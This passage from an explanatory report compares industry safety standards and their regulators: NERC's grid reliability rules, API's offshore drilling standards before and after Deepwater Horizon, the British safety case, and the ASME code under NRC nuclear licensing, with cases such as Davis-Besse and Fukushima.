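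| EOP-011-3, EOP-012-1 | Emergency plans; first rules on freeze protection | 16 Feb 2023 | Never; newer versions replaced them |
| EOP-011-4 | Protecting critical gas facilities from power cuts | 15 Feb 2024 | 1 Oct 2024, with some duties not due until Apr 2027 |
| TOP-002-5 | Forecasts and reserves for extreme cold | 15 Feb 2024 | 1 Oct 2025 |
| EOP-012-2 | Revised rules on freeze protection | 27 Jun 2024 | 1 Oct 2024 |
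| EOP-012-3 | Tighter limits on exemptions | 18 Sep 2025 | 1 Oct 2025 |

When FERC approved the first freeze-protection rules, in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-3 and EOP-012-1* (2023), it immediately told NERC to improve them. Texas RE's *Winter Weatherization Workshop* (2024), a presentation by NERC's regional body in Texas and other agencies, lists the weaknesses. The rules left out some plants that the grid relies on in freezing weather. They let an owner avoid upgrades by declaring a "constraint", without defining the term clearly enough. They also didn't set firm enough deadlines for repairs after a freeze, and they gave owners too long to comply (five years).

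Members then voted down a draft of the changes. In December 2023 the chair of NERC's board warned that the board might have to act alone (Utility Dive, 2023), and the Standards Committee agreed to a quick new vote in January. A revised version passed, but FERC still wanted a narrower definition of a constraint, a review of each constraint by NERC itself, and tighter repair deadlines. FERC remarked that these were "not new issues" and noted in its order (Federal Register, 2024) that the industry had known about the problem since at least 2011.

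FERC gave NERC nine months, until 27 March 2025. Members again failed to agree, and on 4 April the board used its special power to approve EOP-012-3 without them, according to Utility Dive.

Texas moved faster on its own. After the storm, its utility regulator required plants to fix known problems and began winter inspections in the same year. Inspectors visited 340 generating sites in the winter of 2023–24, according to Texas RE's presentation. A storm in January 2024 pushed winter demand to a record, but far fewer gas, coal and nuclear plants failed than in a December 2022 storm. NERC's freeze-protection rules were not yet in force, so they can't explain much of the improvement. The state inspections probably helped, though the January storm was also milder.

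The national rules faced a serious test in January 2026, when cold and ice covered two-thirds of the continent. NERC's chief executive congratulated the industry on doing better, according to the minutes in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). He is not a neutral judge, but the grid did avoid a repeat of 2021. Gas supply is still a gap in the rules, because NERC's standards do not bind gas producers. The 2021 inquiry also noted that apparently no federal agency was responsible for the reliability of interstate gas pipelines.

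### Why members vote no

Support for a first draft can be very low. In June 2023, FERC ordered a standard that would require planners to study how the grid would cope with extreme heat and cold over a wide area, and to prepare fixes if it would fail. The first draft of that standard, TPL-008-1, got 18.17% support in a ballot that Texas RE reported in 2024. A later version passed, and FERC approved it in February 2025.

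The same thing happened with a revised standard on physical attacks against substations. Support in its four ballots between July 2024 and May 2026 was 11.67%, 47.37%, 57.27% and 79.21%, according to NERC. The drafting team has to respond to comments, so voting no with a comment is an easy way to get the text changed. Low support on the first ballot is therefore partly a bargaining position, and doesn't mean that most of the industry opposes having any standard.

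Some of the objections are reasonable. In the substation case, owners with no critical sites wanted to repeat their risk assessments every five years instead of every three, and complained about the cost of outside verification. Others asked whether the word "fault" was precise enough, which matters because a company can be fined for misreading a vague requirement.

Cost matters more when an owner can't be sure of getting the money back. A plant that sells power in a competitive market may have no regulated price through which to recover the cost of freeze protection, and the 2021 inquiry recommended giving owners an opportunity to recover it. Some owners also lack a good technical fix. In a 2023 NERC survey, 62 generator owners with recent freezing problems expected the same causes to put almost all their winter capacity at risk again. Most of them ran wind farms and cited ice on the blades.

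Other no votes are harder to defend. NERC found that people sometimes vote against a standard because they have not read it, and that a company's vote can contradict what its management says. Many companies have too few experts to review the drafts.

A firm deadline from FERC can speed up standard-setting. After gunmen attacked a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write the first standard on physical security, and NERC delivered it on time. The revision that got 11.67% in its first ballot had no such deadline. In December 2022, FERC asked NERC to re-examine the standard, and the final ballot ended in June 2026.

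### Solar storms: a benchmark from two decades of data

A solar storm is a harder case, because the modern grid has experienced few severe ones. A large cloud of magnetised gas from the Sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field, which creates an electric field in the ground. This drives a slowly changing current through long power lines and into transformers built for alternating current. The transformers can overheat, and they draw extra power, which destabilises the voltage. In March 1989 a storm blacked out Quebec in about 90 seconds and left six million people without power, most of them for around nine hours. The 1859 storm known as the Carrington event was probably stronger, but it happened before power grids existed.

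FERC ordered standards for this hazard in 2013. To write them, NERC had to decide how strong a storm companies should prepare for. Its drafting team chose a storm expected once in 100 years, and estimated its strength from about 20 years of magnetic measurements in northern Europe. It set the peak electric field at

E = 8 × α × β volts per kilometre

where α adjusts for magnetic latitude and β for how well the local ground conducts electricity. The latitude factor is α = 0.001 × e^(0.115L), where L is the magnetic latitude in degrees, with limits of 0.1 and 1. At 60 degrees it is about 1, and at 45 degrees about 0.18, which reduces the benchmark to 1.4 volts per kilometre before the ground adjustment.

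Twenty years is very little data for estimating the strength of a 1-in-100-year storm, because there is an 82% chance that no such storm occurs in that time (0.99^20). The team therefore had to extrapolate from weaker storms. It estimated a range of 3 to 8 volts per kilometre and used the top of that range.

NERC had also averaged the field over squares 500 kilometres wide, on the grounds that only a widespread disturbance would bring down a regional grid. The averaging lowered the peak considerably. In 2012, Antti Pulkkinen and colleagues had estimated up to 20 volts per kilometre in places with poorly conducting ground. The engineer John Kappenman and the Foundation for Resilient Societies, a group that campaigns for stronger infrastructure, compared NERC's model with currents measured in American transformers and argued that the model understated the field by a factor of two or more.

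FERC approved the standard in 2016 but partly agreed with the critics. It told NERC not to rely only on averaged data and to collect more measurements. NERC added a second benchmark of 12 volts per kilometre for local peaks. Since 2020 the approved standard has required a plan to fix weaknesses found under either benchmark. Owners have two years to change their procedures and four years to install equipment, with extensions possible.

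Whether a 1-in-100-year storm is severe enough is a separate question. At least one storm that strong has about a 40% chance of occurring in 50 years, while the older earthquake maps used shaking with only a 2% chance in the same period. Experts also disagree about how likely the most extreme storms are. Pete Riley estimated in 2012 that another Carrington-sized storm had a 12% chance of occurring within a decade, while David Moriña and colleagues put it below 2% in 2019. The strong storm of May 2024 caused no major blackout, but that is weak evidence of what a Carrington-sized one would do.

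### Rewriting the process

In February 2025 NERC's board set up a task force, made up mostly of people from the industry, to overhaul how NERC writes standards. A target of 12 months per standard was suggested for the task force's scope, but the board left it out of its resolution and asked only for a much more efficient process.

In its July 2025 white paper, the task force concluded that the old process had coped with traditional problems such as trees and training but was too slow for a grid that is changing quickly. The number of registered voters had also fallen by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and four of the ten segments had never reached full weight. Changes made in 2023 had saved only a little time. The board had needed to override its members twice, which convinced the task force that small adjustments were not enough.

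The board accepted the final recommendations in February 2026. NERC's technical committee would vet and rank proposals twice a year to weed out weak ones before drafting begins. Most negotiation would happen early, and the final ballot would confirm agreement. Urgent projects, such as those that FERC orders, could take a faster route. The plan also abolishes the Standards Committee and gives oversight to a new subcommittee.

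The task force had considered replacing the open ballot with a standing group of 22 representatives, but the draft rules that NERC published in May 2026 keep the open ballot. They merge the two customer segments and combine generators with marketers. If the other segments stay roughly as they are, the industry will hold five of eight segments instead of six of ten, so it will keep its veto.

Curry's *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* reports that utilities worry NERC is putting speed ahead of quality and that their experts will have less time to review drafts. WIRAB (2026), an advisory body for the western states and provinces, supported the reform but warned that "procedural efficiency is not itself a reliability outcome". The warning is fair, though the slow process also produced weak drafts in the cold-weather case.

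NERC can already move quickly. It began work on standards for large computing loads in March 2026, because data centres had been disconnecting from the grid suddenly and in large numbers, and the standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC's April draft would have required sites of at least 20 megawatts connected at 60 kilovolts or more to register, but the version that passed narrowed this to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC planned to send the standards to FERC by the end of the year.

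The overhaul will take longer. NERC expects to bring the new rules to its board in spring 2027, and FERC must then approve them. Before that, the same members must vote on the revised manual for writing standards.

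## Offshore drilling: industry standards before and after Deepwater Horizon

The American Petroleum Institute (API) writes the oil industry's safety standards and also lobbies for the industry, unlike NERC, which writes standards for power companies but is not their trade association. The federal government relied heavily on API's standards to regulate offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, and it still does.

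### A lobby that writes standards

API began as a trade association in 1919 and published its first standard, on drill pipe threads, in 1924. It has since produced nearly 700 standards and recommended practices, according to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023). In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, written for API, Van Ryan (2011) counted more than 235 on exploration and production, and government regulations cited 80 of them.

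The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling at the time. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue. It incorporated many of API's documents into its regulations by reference, which made them binding.

In 1991, MMS proposed that every offshore operator should have a safety management programme, with written procedures for tasks such as analysing hazards, maintaining critical equipment and investigating accidents. API asked it to wait until the industry had written its own standard. MMS agreed and helped with the drafting. The resulting standard, Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), came out in 1993 and was voluntary. The first edition did not cover drilling rigs, as the campaign group Oil Change International's *API Is Compromised Says Deepwater Report* points out.

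RP 75 was a management-system standard. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, criticised the standard's wording in its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016). The standard mostly set out what companies "should" do, and it called for reducing risks "where unacceptable" without defining "unacceptable". Each company could therefore decide how much risk to accept, as device makers can under ISO 14971.

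Surveys in 1995 and 1996 convinced MMS that companies were "well on their way" to adopting such programmes, and it put off deciding whether to require them. It reconsidered requiring them in 2006, with a study of 310 incidents that had killed 13 people and injured 97. Most of the incidents involved failures in hazard analysis, operating procedures, equipment integrity or the handling of changes. RP 75 had covered these subjects for years, which suggests that voluntary adoption was not working well enough.

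The industry still objected. API argued that offshore companies had an admirable safety record, that voluntary programmes could suit each company's culture, and that a detailed written plan would not ensure better performance. At a 2009 workshop of the Offshore Operators Committee, an industry group that included BP, a speaker compared the proposed rule to a hurricane. MMS had not finished the rule by April 2010.

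### The blowout and the missing rules

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig that Transocean owned and BP had hired to drill the Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana. On 20 April 2010, the crew was preparing to seal the well and leave it until BP was ready to produce oil. Halliburton, another contractor, had pumped cement into the well to keep oil and gas out.

The crew checked the cement with a negative-pressure test. They replaced some of the heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater to reduce the pressure inside the well, then watched for signs that oil or gas was pushing in. If the cement had sealed the well, the pressure should have stayed at zero after they released it, but in the drill pipe it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A second line showed no flow, and the crew decided the test had succeeded. The National Academies traced the accident to the decision to go ahead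 despite several such warnings.

As the crew removed more mud, gas rose to the rig and exploded. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to close the well in an emergency, failed to seal it. The disaster killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. The official description of the presidential commission's report, *Deep Water* (GPO, 2011), puts the spill at nearly 5 million barrels. *Board Action Report*, a CSB memorandum (Messer, 2025), gives about 4 million. A federal judge reached the same figure in 2015 and found that 3.19 million barrels of it entered the sea, because BP had collected the rest.

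BP later estimated that the spill cost it about $65 billion. Federal law at the time capped an operator's liability for economic damage at $75 million, with exceptions such as gross negligence. BP waived the cap and could afford to pay, but many companies that drill in the Gulf could not have paid that much.

Federal rules did not require a negative-pressure test, and the industry had no written standard for interpreting one. The presidential commission found in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its report, that there were also no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well or testing the cement. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, but the job went ahead. A rule that defined a failed pressure test could have given the crew a clear reason to stop.

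The Interior Department's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* concluded that BP, Transocean and Halliburton had violated several existing rules, so missing rules were only part of the problem.

### Why few injuries said little about blowouts

BP reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75% since 1999. On the day of the explosion, BP and Transocean managers visited the rig and praised its seven years without an injury that kept someone off work. The industry had used the same kind of evidence to argue against the safety management rule.

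The National Academies distinguish occupational safety, which concerns accidents to individual workers, from system safety, which concerns accidents that could destroy a whole rig. Falls and crushed fingers happen often enough to track, and a company can reduce them with handrails, gloves and better habits, but these measures don't make the cement sealing a well more likely to hold.

Suppose a rig has ten injuries a year and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a blowout. New training halves the injuries, while cuts to maintenance triple the chance of a blowout. The rig now looks safer to its manager, who sees five injuries instead of ten and still has a 99.7% chance of getting through the year without a blowout.

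In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety while neglecting the risk of a major accident. Despite this warning, BP's risk assessment for the Macondo well covered more likely problems, such as a stuck pipe, but left out a blowout, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

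Between 1996 and 2009, companies reported 79 accidents in the American part of the Gulf of Mexico in which oil or gas flowed out of control, nearly six a year. That count was more relevant to the risk than the Gulf's record of about 30 years without a major spill from a well, which followed the Ixtoc blowout off Mexico in 1979. By the rule of three, 30 clean years are compatible with a yearly chance of a major spill as high as about 10%. The industry had also moved into much deeper water, so the early years were a poor guide to the risk.

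### The commission's criticism and API's reply

The commission acknowledged API's technical expertise but concluded that its reliability as a standard-setter was "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist". API regularly resisted safety rules that might raise costs, and had opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks. One industry representative said that API's proposed safety standards were increasingly set at the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily meet. The regulator then copied these standards into federal rules. The commission wanted the industry to set up a new safety body, separate from API.

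According to Van Ryan, API's Erik Milito replied that the commission had cast doubt on an entire industry because of "a single incident" and had overlooked safeguards that companies introduced before and after the accident. His objection has some merit, since the "lowest common denominator" charge came from insiders and the commission's chapter does not systematically compare API's standards with the best companies' practices. But the 79 earlier accidents and the long resistance to the safety management rule are evidence independent of Macondo. API's lobbying role also gave it a reason, beyond the usual pressure to reach consensus, to keep its standards cheap to meet.

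### Mandatory programmes, audited under API's own centre

In October 2010, the Interior Department made safety management programmes mandatory, with RP 75 as their basis. It also broke up MMS and later moved safety regulation to a separate agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

API responded to the commission by creating the Center for Offshore Safety in March 2011. It put the centre inside API, against the commission's advice, and kept the power to approve the centre's board members and annual plans. By March 2021 the centre had 18 members, including 11 of the roughly 60 offshore operators.

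Under a 2013 rule, operators must hire an outside auditor for their programmes, which BSEE does not normally audit itself. Since 2015, the auditor has needed accreditation from the Center for Offshore Safety, a unit of API. API thus writes the main standard, and its Center decides who may check compliance with it. Delimatsis and colleagues also found no requirement in the rule to prevent conflicts of interest between auditors and the operators that hire them.

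In the first round of audits, companies used such different methods that BSEE could not tell how well many programmes worked. The centre made later audits more consistent, but they kept finding the same weaknesses. In the third round, which ended in 2019, all the operators covered had developed a programme, but half of the deficiencies concerned putting it into practice. More than 60% of the deficiencies fell into five areas, including the four that MMS had identified in 2006. API was partly right to warn about plans on paper, but the voluntary version had done no better.

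The known penalties are mostly for missing documents. In 2013, for example, BSEE ordered five operators to stop work for not submitting audit plans and audits. BSEE has not shown whether companies with better audit results lose control of wells less often.

The standard has improved. API (2019) announced a fourth edition of RP 75, and in June 2025 the CSB accepted it. The CSB had originally asked API for a stricter standard, one with an explicit goal for reducing the risk of major accidents. But BSEE's *2025 Regulatory Agenda Table* (2025) shows that federal rules still cited the third edition, from 2004, so the law did not yet require anyone to follow the edition that the CSB had accepted.

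### Ten years of changes to the well-control rule

BSEE took six years to issue a full set of new rules on blowout preventers and well control. The 2016 rule tightened requirements for well design, cementing and monitoring, and incorporated ten newer industry standards, according to Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. BSEE had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers by the time it relaxed parts of the rule in 2019. API welcomed the revision and said it would help manage risks, according to Offshore Engineer's *BSEE Revises Well Control Rule*.

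Under the next administration, BSEE said the 2019 version had "weakened certain safety provisions". The agency's 2023 rule required blowout preventers to be able to close and seal the well at all times, up to the highest pressure expected at the surface.

In February 2026, BSEE proposed giving operators 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer. They would also no longer have to send BSEE the qualifications of their independent inspectors unless it asked. BSEE estimates the savings at $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year for the whole industry (Federal Register, 2026). It expects no loss of safety, but the savings are so small that even a slight increase in the risk of a blowout would outweigh them.

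Regulators are also slow to adopt new editions of the standards they incorporate. NIST's database entry *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) shows that a rule published in June 2026 added the 2018 edition of API's standard for well-control equipment to the regulations.

In July 2026, the Interior Department merged BSEE with the bureau that leases the seabed, reversing a reform made after the disaster. Former investigators warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). In August, the new agency proposed changes to the Arctic drilling rules, including those on monitoring blowout preventers and keeping a relief rig available (Offshore, *US Interior Department proposes updates to Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*).

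### Britain after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fire burst pipelines that carried gas from other platforms. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

Britain introduced the safety case in 1992 after a public inquiry. The operator of an installation must identify everything that could cause a major accident and explain how it will control each hazard. The regulator must accept the case before work begins, much as a reactor operator must obtain a licence. The owner of a drilling rig also needs its own safety case. The American rule instead places the duty on the well's operator, although contractors such as Transocean run the rigs.

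The operator must show that it has reduced risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". It can reject a further precaution only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a $15 million fire wall would cut the chance of an explosion that kills 100 people from 2% to 1% over a platform's life, saving one life on average. If a life is valued at $10 million, the wall would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British test, the operator would probably still have to build it, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

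This requirement can become stricter without a new regulation, since a precaution that is too expensive today may be reasonable once its price falls. The regulator can also challenge an operator's judgment about risk. According to the CSB, RP 75 gave American officials no basis for doing so.

Supporters of the safety case often point out that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission took this as evidence that regulation and safety culture matter. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the safety case, because the European figures include Norway, which has a different system. Like the injury rates that reassured BP, these death rates also mainly reflect smaller accidents, because they cover years without a major disaster.

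British waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. That is encouraging, but the Gulf had also gone about 30 years without a major well spill before Deepwater Horizon. In 2003, a corroded gas line burst on BP's Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea and flooded it with methane. The day was windy and the gas did not ignite. BP admitted breaking the law and paid a fine of $290,000.

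Australia was also using safety cases in 2009, when its Montara well blew out after a cement seal failed. The safety case covered the platform, while a different regulator, in the Northern Territory, oversaw the well's design.

The CSB favours the safety-case approach but concedes that it is harder to operate than a checklist and needs a well-funded regulator with enough expertise to challenge companies. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them. An earlier example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible for the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown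 for more than 30 years.

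## Boilers and nuclear reactors: a private code under a licensing regulator

Offshore drilling companies held off a binding safety management rule for 17 years after their industry wrote its own standard. Boiler makers faced binding rules much sooner, because states began turning the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code into law soon after it came out in 1915. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, now relies on a descendant of that code but decides for itself how safe a reactor must be.

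### The boiler code and its inspectors

A boiler holds water and steam under pressure, and a weak shell can burst with enough force to level a building. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports 159 explosions in the United States in 1880, when consistent guidelines and inspections hardly existed. In 1905 the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler recorded about 450 explosions and 383 deaths. One explosion that March, at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117, according to ASME.

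Massachusetts wrote boiler rules in 1907 and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers might have had to build a different boiler for each state, and ASME set up a committee that year to write a common code. The first edition had 114 pages and limited a boiler to a fifth of the pressure calculated to burst it.

The code still needed someone to enforce it. ASME's president recalled at the code's centenary that no system existed in 1914 for applying it uniformly. State inspectors formed the National Board in 1919 to agree on common practices and qualifications. Many inspectors worked for insurers, which had to pay when a boiler burst. Parts of the code are now law in 49 states.

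Between 1992 and 2001, the National Board recorded 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels, or about 13 a year. The death rate, adjusted for population, had fallen by about 99% since 1905. The counts for the two periods are not strictly comparable, because they cover different equipment and the board had changed its reporting form to make the data more accurate, as the National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) explains.

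The code and the inspections together probably deserve much of the credit for the fall, but the evidence isn't enough to estimate a percentage. Explosions became rarer even as steam pressures rose many times over, and *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's magazine, credits codes and standards with making pressure vessels reliable. But steel improved over the same period, and factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors. Deaths from locomotive boilers, which ASME's code did not govern, also dropped sharply after Congress created a federal inspection service for them in 1911.

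Boilers also exploded often enough for a standards committee to learn quickly which designs failed, and for insurers to charge more for them.

### How the NRC adopts the code

Twelve of the code's 28 books now cover nuclear components. The NRC makes specific editions binding through a regulation, eCFR's *Codes and standards*, and its staff sit on ASME's committees alongside plant owners and manufacturers. If a new edition still contains something the NRC seriously objects to, the NRC attaches a condition, as NRC's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026) explains. Some conditions are stricter than ASME's rules, while others waive requirements that research has shown to be needlessly strict. The NRC must justify each part of the code that it does not adopt. It also publishes a list of the "code cases", ASME's optional alternatives to the code's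 rules, that it has not approved.

The NRC takes about three years to adopt a new edition of the ASME code. ASME publishes one every second July, and the 2021 edition took effect in federal rules on 30 September 2024. The NRC proposed to adopt the 2023 edition only in February 2026, after the 2025 edition had come out. Code cases that need no conditions have a faster route. The batch in the NRC's *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Unconditioned Code Cases* (2025) took effect four months after publication. The NRC now lets existing plants keep an old edition for two inspection intervals, or roughly 20 years. These delays are tolerable because new editions seldom change the code's basic approach.

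The NRC relies on private standards about as heavily as the old offshore regulator did. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Report* lists only two government-unique standards, both guidance on radioactive materials and radiation protection. The main difference is supervision. Nobody may run a reactor without a licence, which the NRC grants only after reviewing the design and the owner's plans. It then stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant and sends specialist teams to join them.

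### How safe a reactor has to be

ASME's code covers matters such as how thick a pipe must be and how to inspect its welds, but not how likely a meltdown is allowed to be or whether a plant has enough backup pumps.

The NRC set its own goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death from other causes, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer. Americans then had about a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allows 5 in 10 million. For practical use, the NRC also has two simpler benchmarks:

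- Core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to melt, should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.
- A large release of radioactivity, too early for people nearby to evacuate, should happen no more than once in 100,000.

These are goals and not legal limits, but they are as explicit as the earthquake collapse target in building standards.

Engineers estimate these chances with probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would have to fail for each one to damage the core, and add up the probabilities. Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails 5% of the time, and in 10% of cases the staff cannot restore power in time. If the generators fail independently, the yearly chance of core damage by this route is

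0.03 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0000075

or about 1 in 130,000. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single cause, such as a flood, disables both generators. The chance rises to about 1 in 27,000, five times as high. The answer can therefore depend mostly on whether somebody thought of the flood.

Accident records are a weak check on these estimates. The United States has about 95 reactors, so if each exactly met the target, the country would see core damage about once a century. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one major core accident at a large plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At the target rate, the chance of at least one such accident in that time is 39%. But the record is also consistent, at the 95% level, with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, ten times the target. Worldwide, five large power reactors have suffered severe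 core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000, but three of the five were at Fukushima and were damaged because of the same tsunami.

Engineers can check a risk model's inputs better than its estimate of total risk. They know from thousands of tests how often a diesel generator fails to start. The NRC also tracks precursors, incidents that removed some of the protection against core damage. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) found that the yearly number of precursors had fallen by about 60% in 25 years. This decline is much better evidence of safety than 25 years without a meltdown. However, the NRC uses risk models to decide which incidents count as precursors, so the count can miss dangers that the models omit.

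### Davis-Besse: a hole that the inspections missed

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio belonged to FirstEnergy, the company whose lines later sagged into trees and set off the 2003 blackout. Its reactor vessel was steel, with a removable lid, or head, about 6.6 inches thick that had nozzles for the control rods passing through it. The cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel, so a thin stainless steel liner protected the inside of the vessel but not the outside.

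In 1993, the industry and the NRC had considered whether a cracked nozzle could leak enough acid to eat away the head. The industry concluded this was unlikely because someone would notice the leak first, and the NRC agreed, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure. ASME's code required visual checks for leaks, but inspectors could do them without removing the head's insulation.

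In 2001, inspectors found dangerous cracks in nozzles at another plant. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked for more time, and the NRC let Davis-Besse run until February 2002, partly because of a risk estimate. GAO's 2004 report *Nuclear Regulation* concluded that the estimate was flawed and understated the danger.

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle at Davis-Besse found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went all the way through the steel of the reactor vessel head. Only the liner, which was not designed to contain the pressure, was holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes the discovery as accidental. The NRC later estimated that the chance of core damage in the preceding year had been about 0.6%, 60 times the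 goal of 0.01%.

There had been many warning signs, including rust that repeatedly clogged the filters of radiation monitors and reddish deposits on the head in photographs from 2000. FirstEnergy had put off cutting openings that would have made the head easier to inspect. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million after admitting that employees had misled the NRC, whose resident inspectors were on site throughout. A task force made 51 recommendations to the agency, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

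In February 2003, before ASME had changed its code, the NRC ordered plants with this type of reactor to examine the bare metal of the whole head. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the order would apply until the code had requirements the NRC could accept. That took until September 2008, when the NRC made a new ASME inspection method binding, with conditions. If the NRC had had to rely on the ASME committee, it would have had no adequate inspection rule for more than six years after the discovery.

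### Fukushima: the regulator sets the task

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was prepared for a wave less than half that height. Water disabled almost all the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Three years earlier, the plant's owner had calculated that a wave of this size was possible but had not acted on the result.

A year after the Fukushima disaster, the NRC ordered American plants to be able to keep their fuel cool after an event worse than they were designed for, even with no normal power for an indefinite period. It left the method to the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, wrote a plan called FLEX, which the NRC accepted with clarifications in August 2012. Under FLEX, plants rely first on installed equipment such as batteries, then on portable pumps and generators stored on site,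 and finally on equipment that two national depots can deliver within 24 hours. Most plants had complied by the end of 2016, and the industry put its total spending on applying the lessons of Fukushima at about $4 billion.

FLEX was not a consensus standard, and the nuclear lobby that wrote it had the same conflict of interest as API. But API wrote its offshore safety standard without a government target, while the nuclear lobby had to satisfy an order with a deadline and a regulator that checked each plant. The NRC could still weaken the result, and in 2019 its commissioners voted 3–2 to drop a proposal that would have required the emergency equipment to withstand newly estimated floods and earthquakes.

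### Why plants watch one another

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO tells the chief executives how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO does not publish the grades, which makes companies more candid but stops the public from checking its work. The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted the oil industry to create a similar organization.

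INPO works best when a regulator backs it. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, describes how INPO spent years warning the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. At Davis-Besse, INPO's reviews did not stop the corrosion.

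Plant owners also share the cost of an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. The pool totals roughly $16 billion. This eases the judgment-proof problem, since victims don't depend on the assets of one company. But the Act also caps liability, and the Japanese government has put the cost of Fukushima at well over $100 billion.

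The shared bill is probably too small to explain why companies police one another. If each of the other 94 reactors had a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a large release, one reactor's expected contribution would be about $150,000 a year (94 × 0.00001 × $158 million), which is small for a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity. Owners have more to fear from the political reaction. After Fukushima, Japan shut all its reactors for a time and Germany decided to close its reactors permanently.

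### The cost of the model, and the changes since 2025

All this supervision is slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent over $500 million preparing its first design for NRC review. It applied at the end of 2016 and received certification in January 2023. Contested hearings often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Licensing is only part of a reactor's cost, and American builders have also run far over budget after getting their licences. Delay can also lead to deaths if it keeps a dirtier technology in use. Lucas Henneman and colleagues attributed 460,000 American deaths between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from coal plants.

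Congress told the NRC in 2024 to become more efficient, and an executive order in May 2025 set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The NRC now aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the agency has limited its independent safety committee's reviews to new or especially important issues. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which favours lower licensing fees, warned that sweeping reorganisation could slow the agency down.

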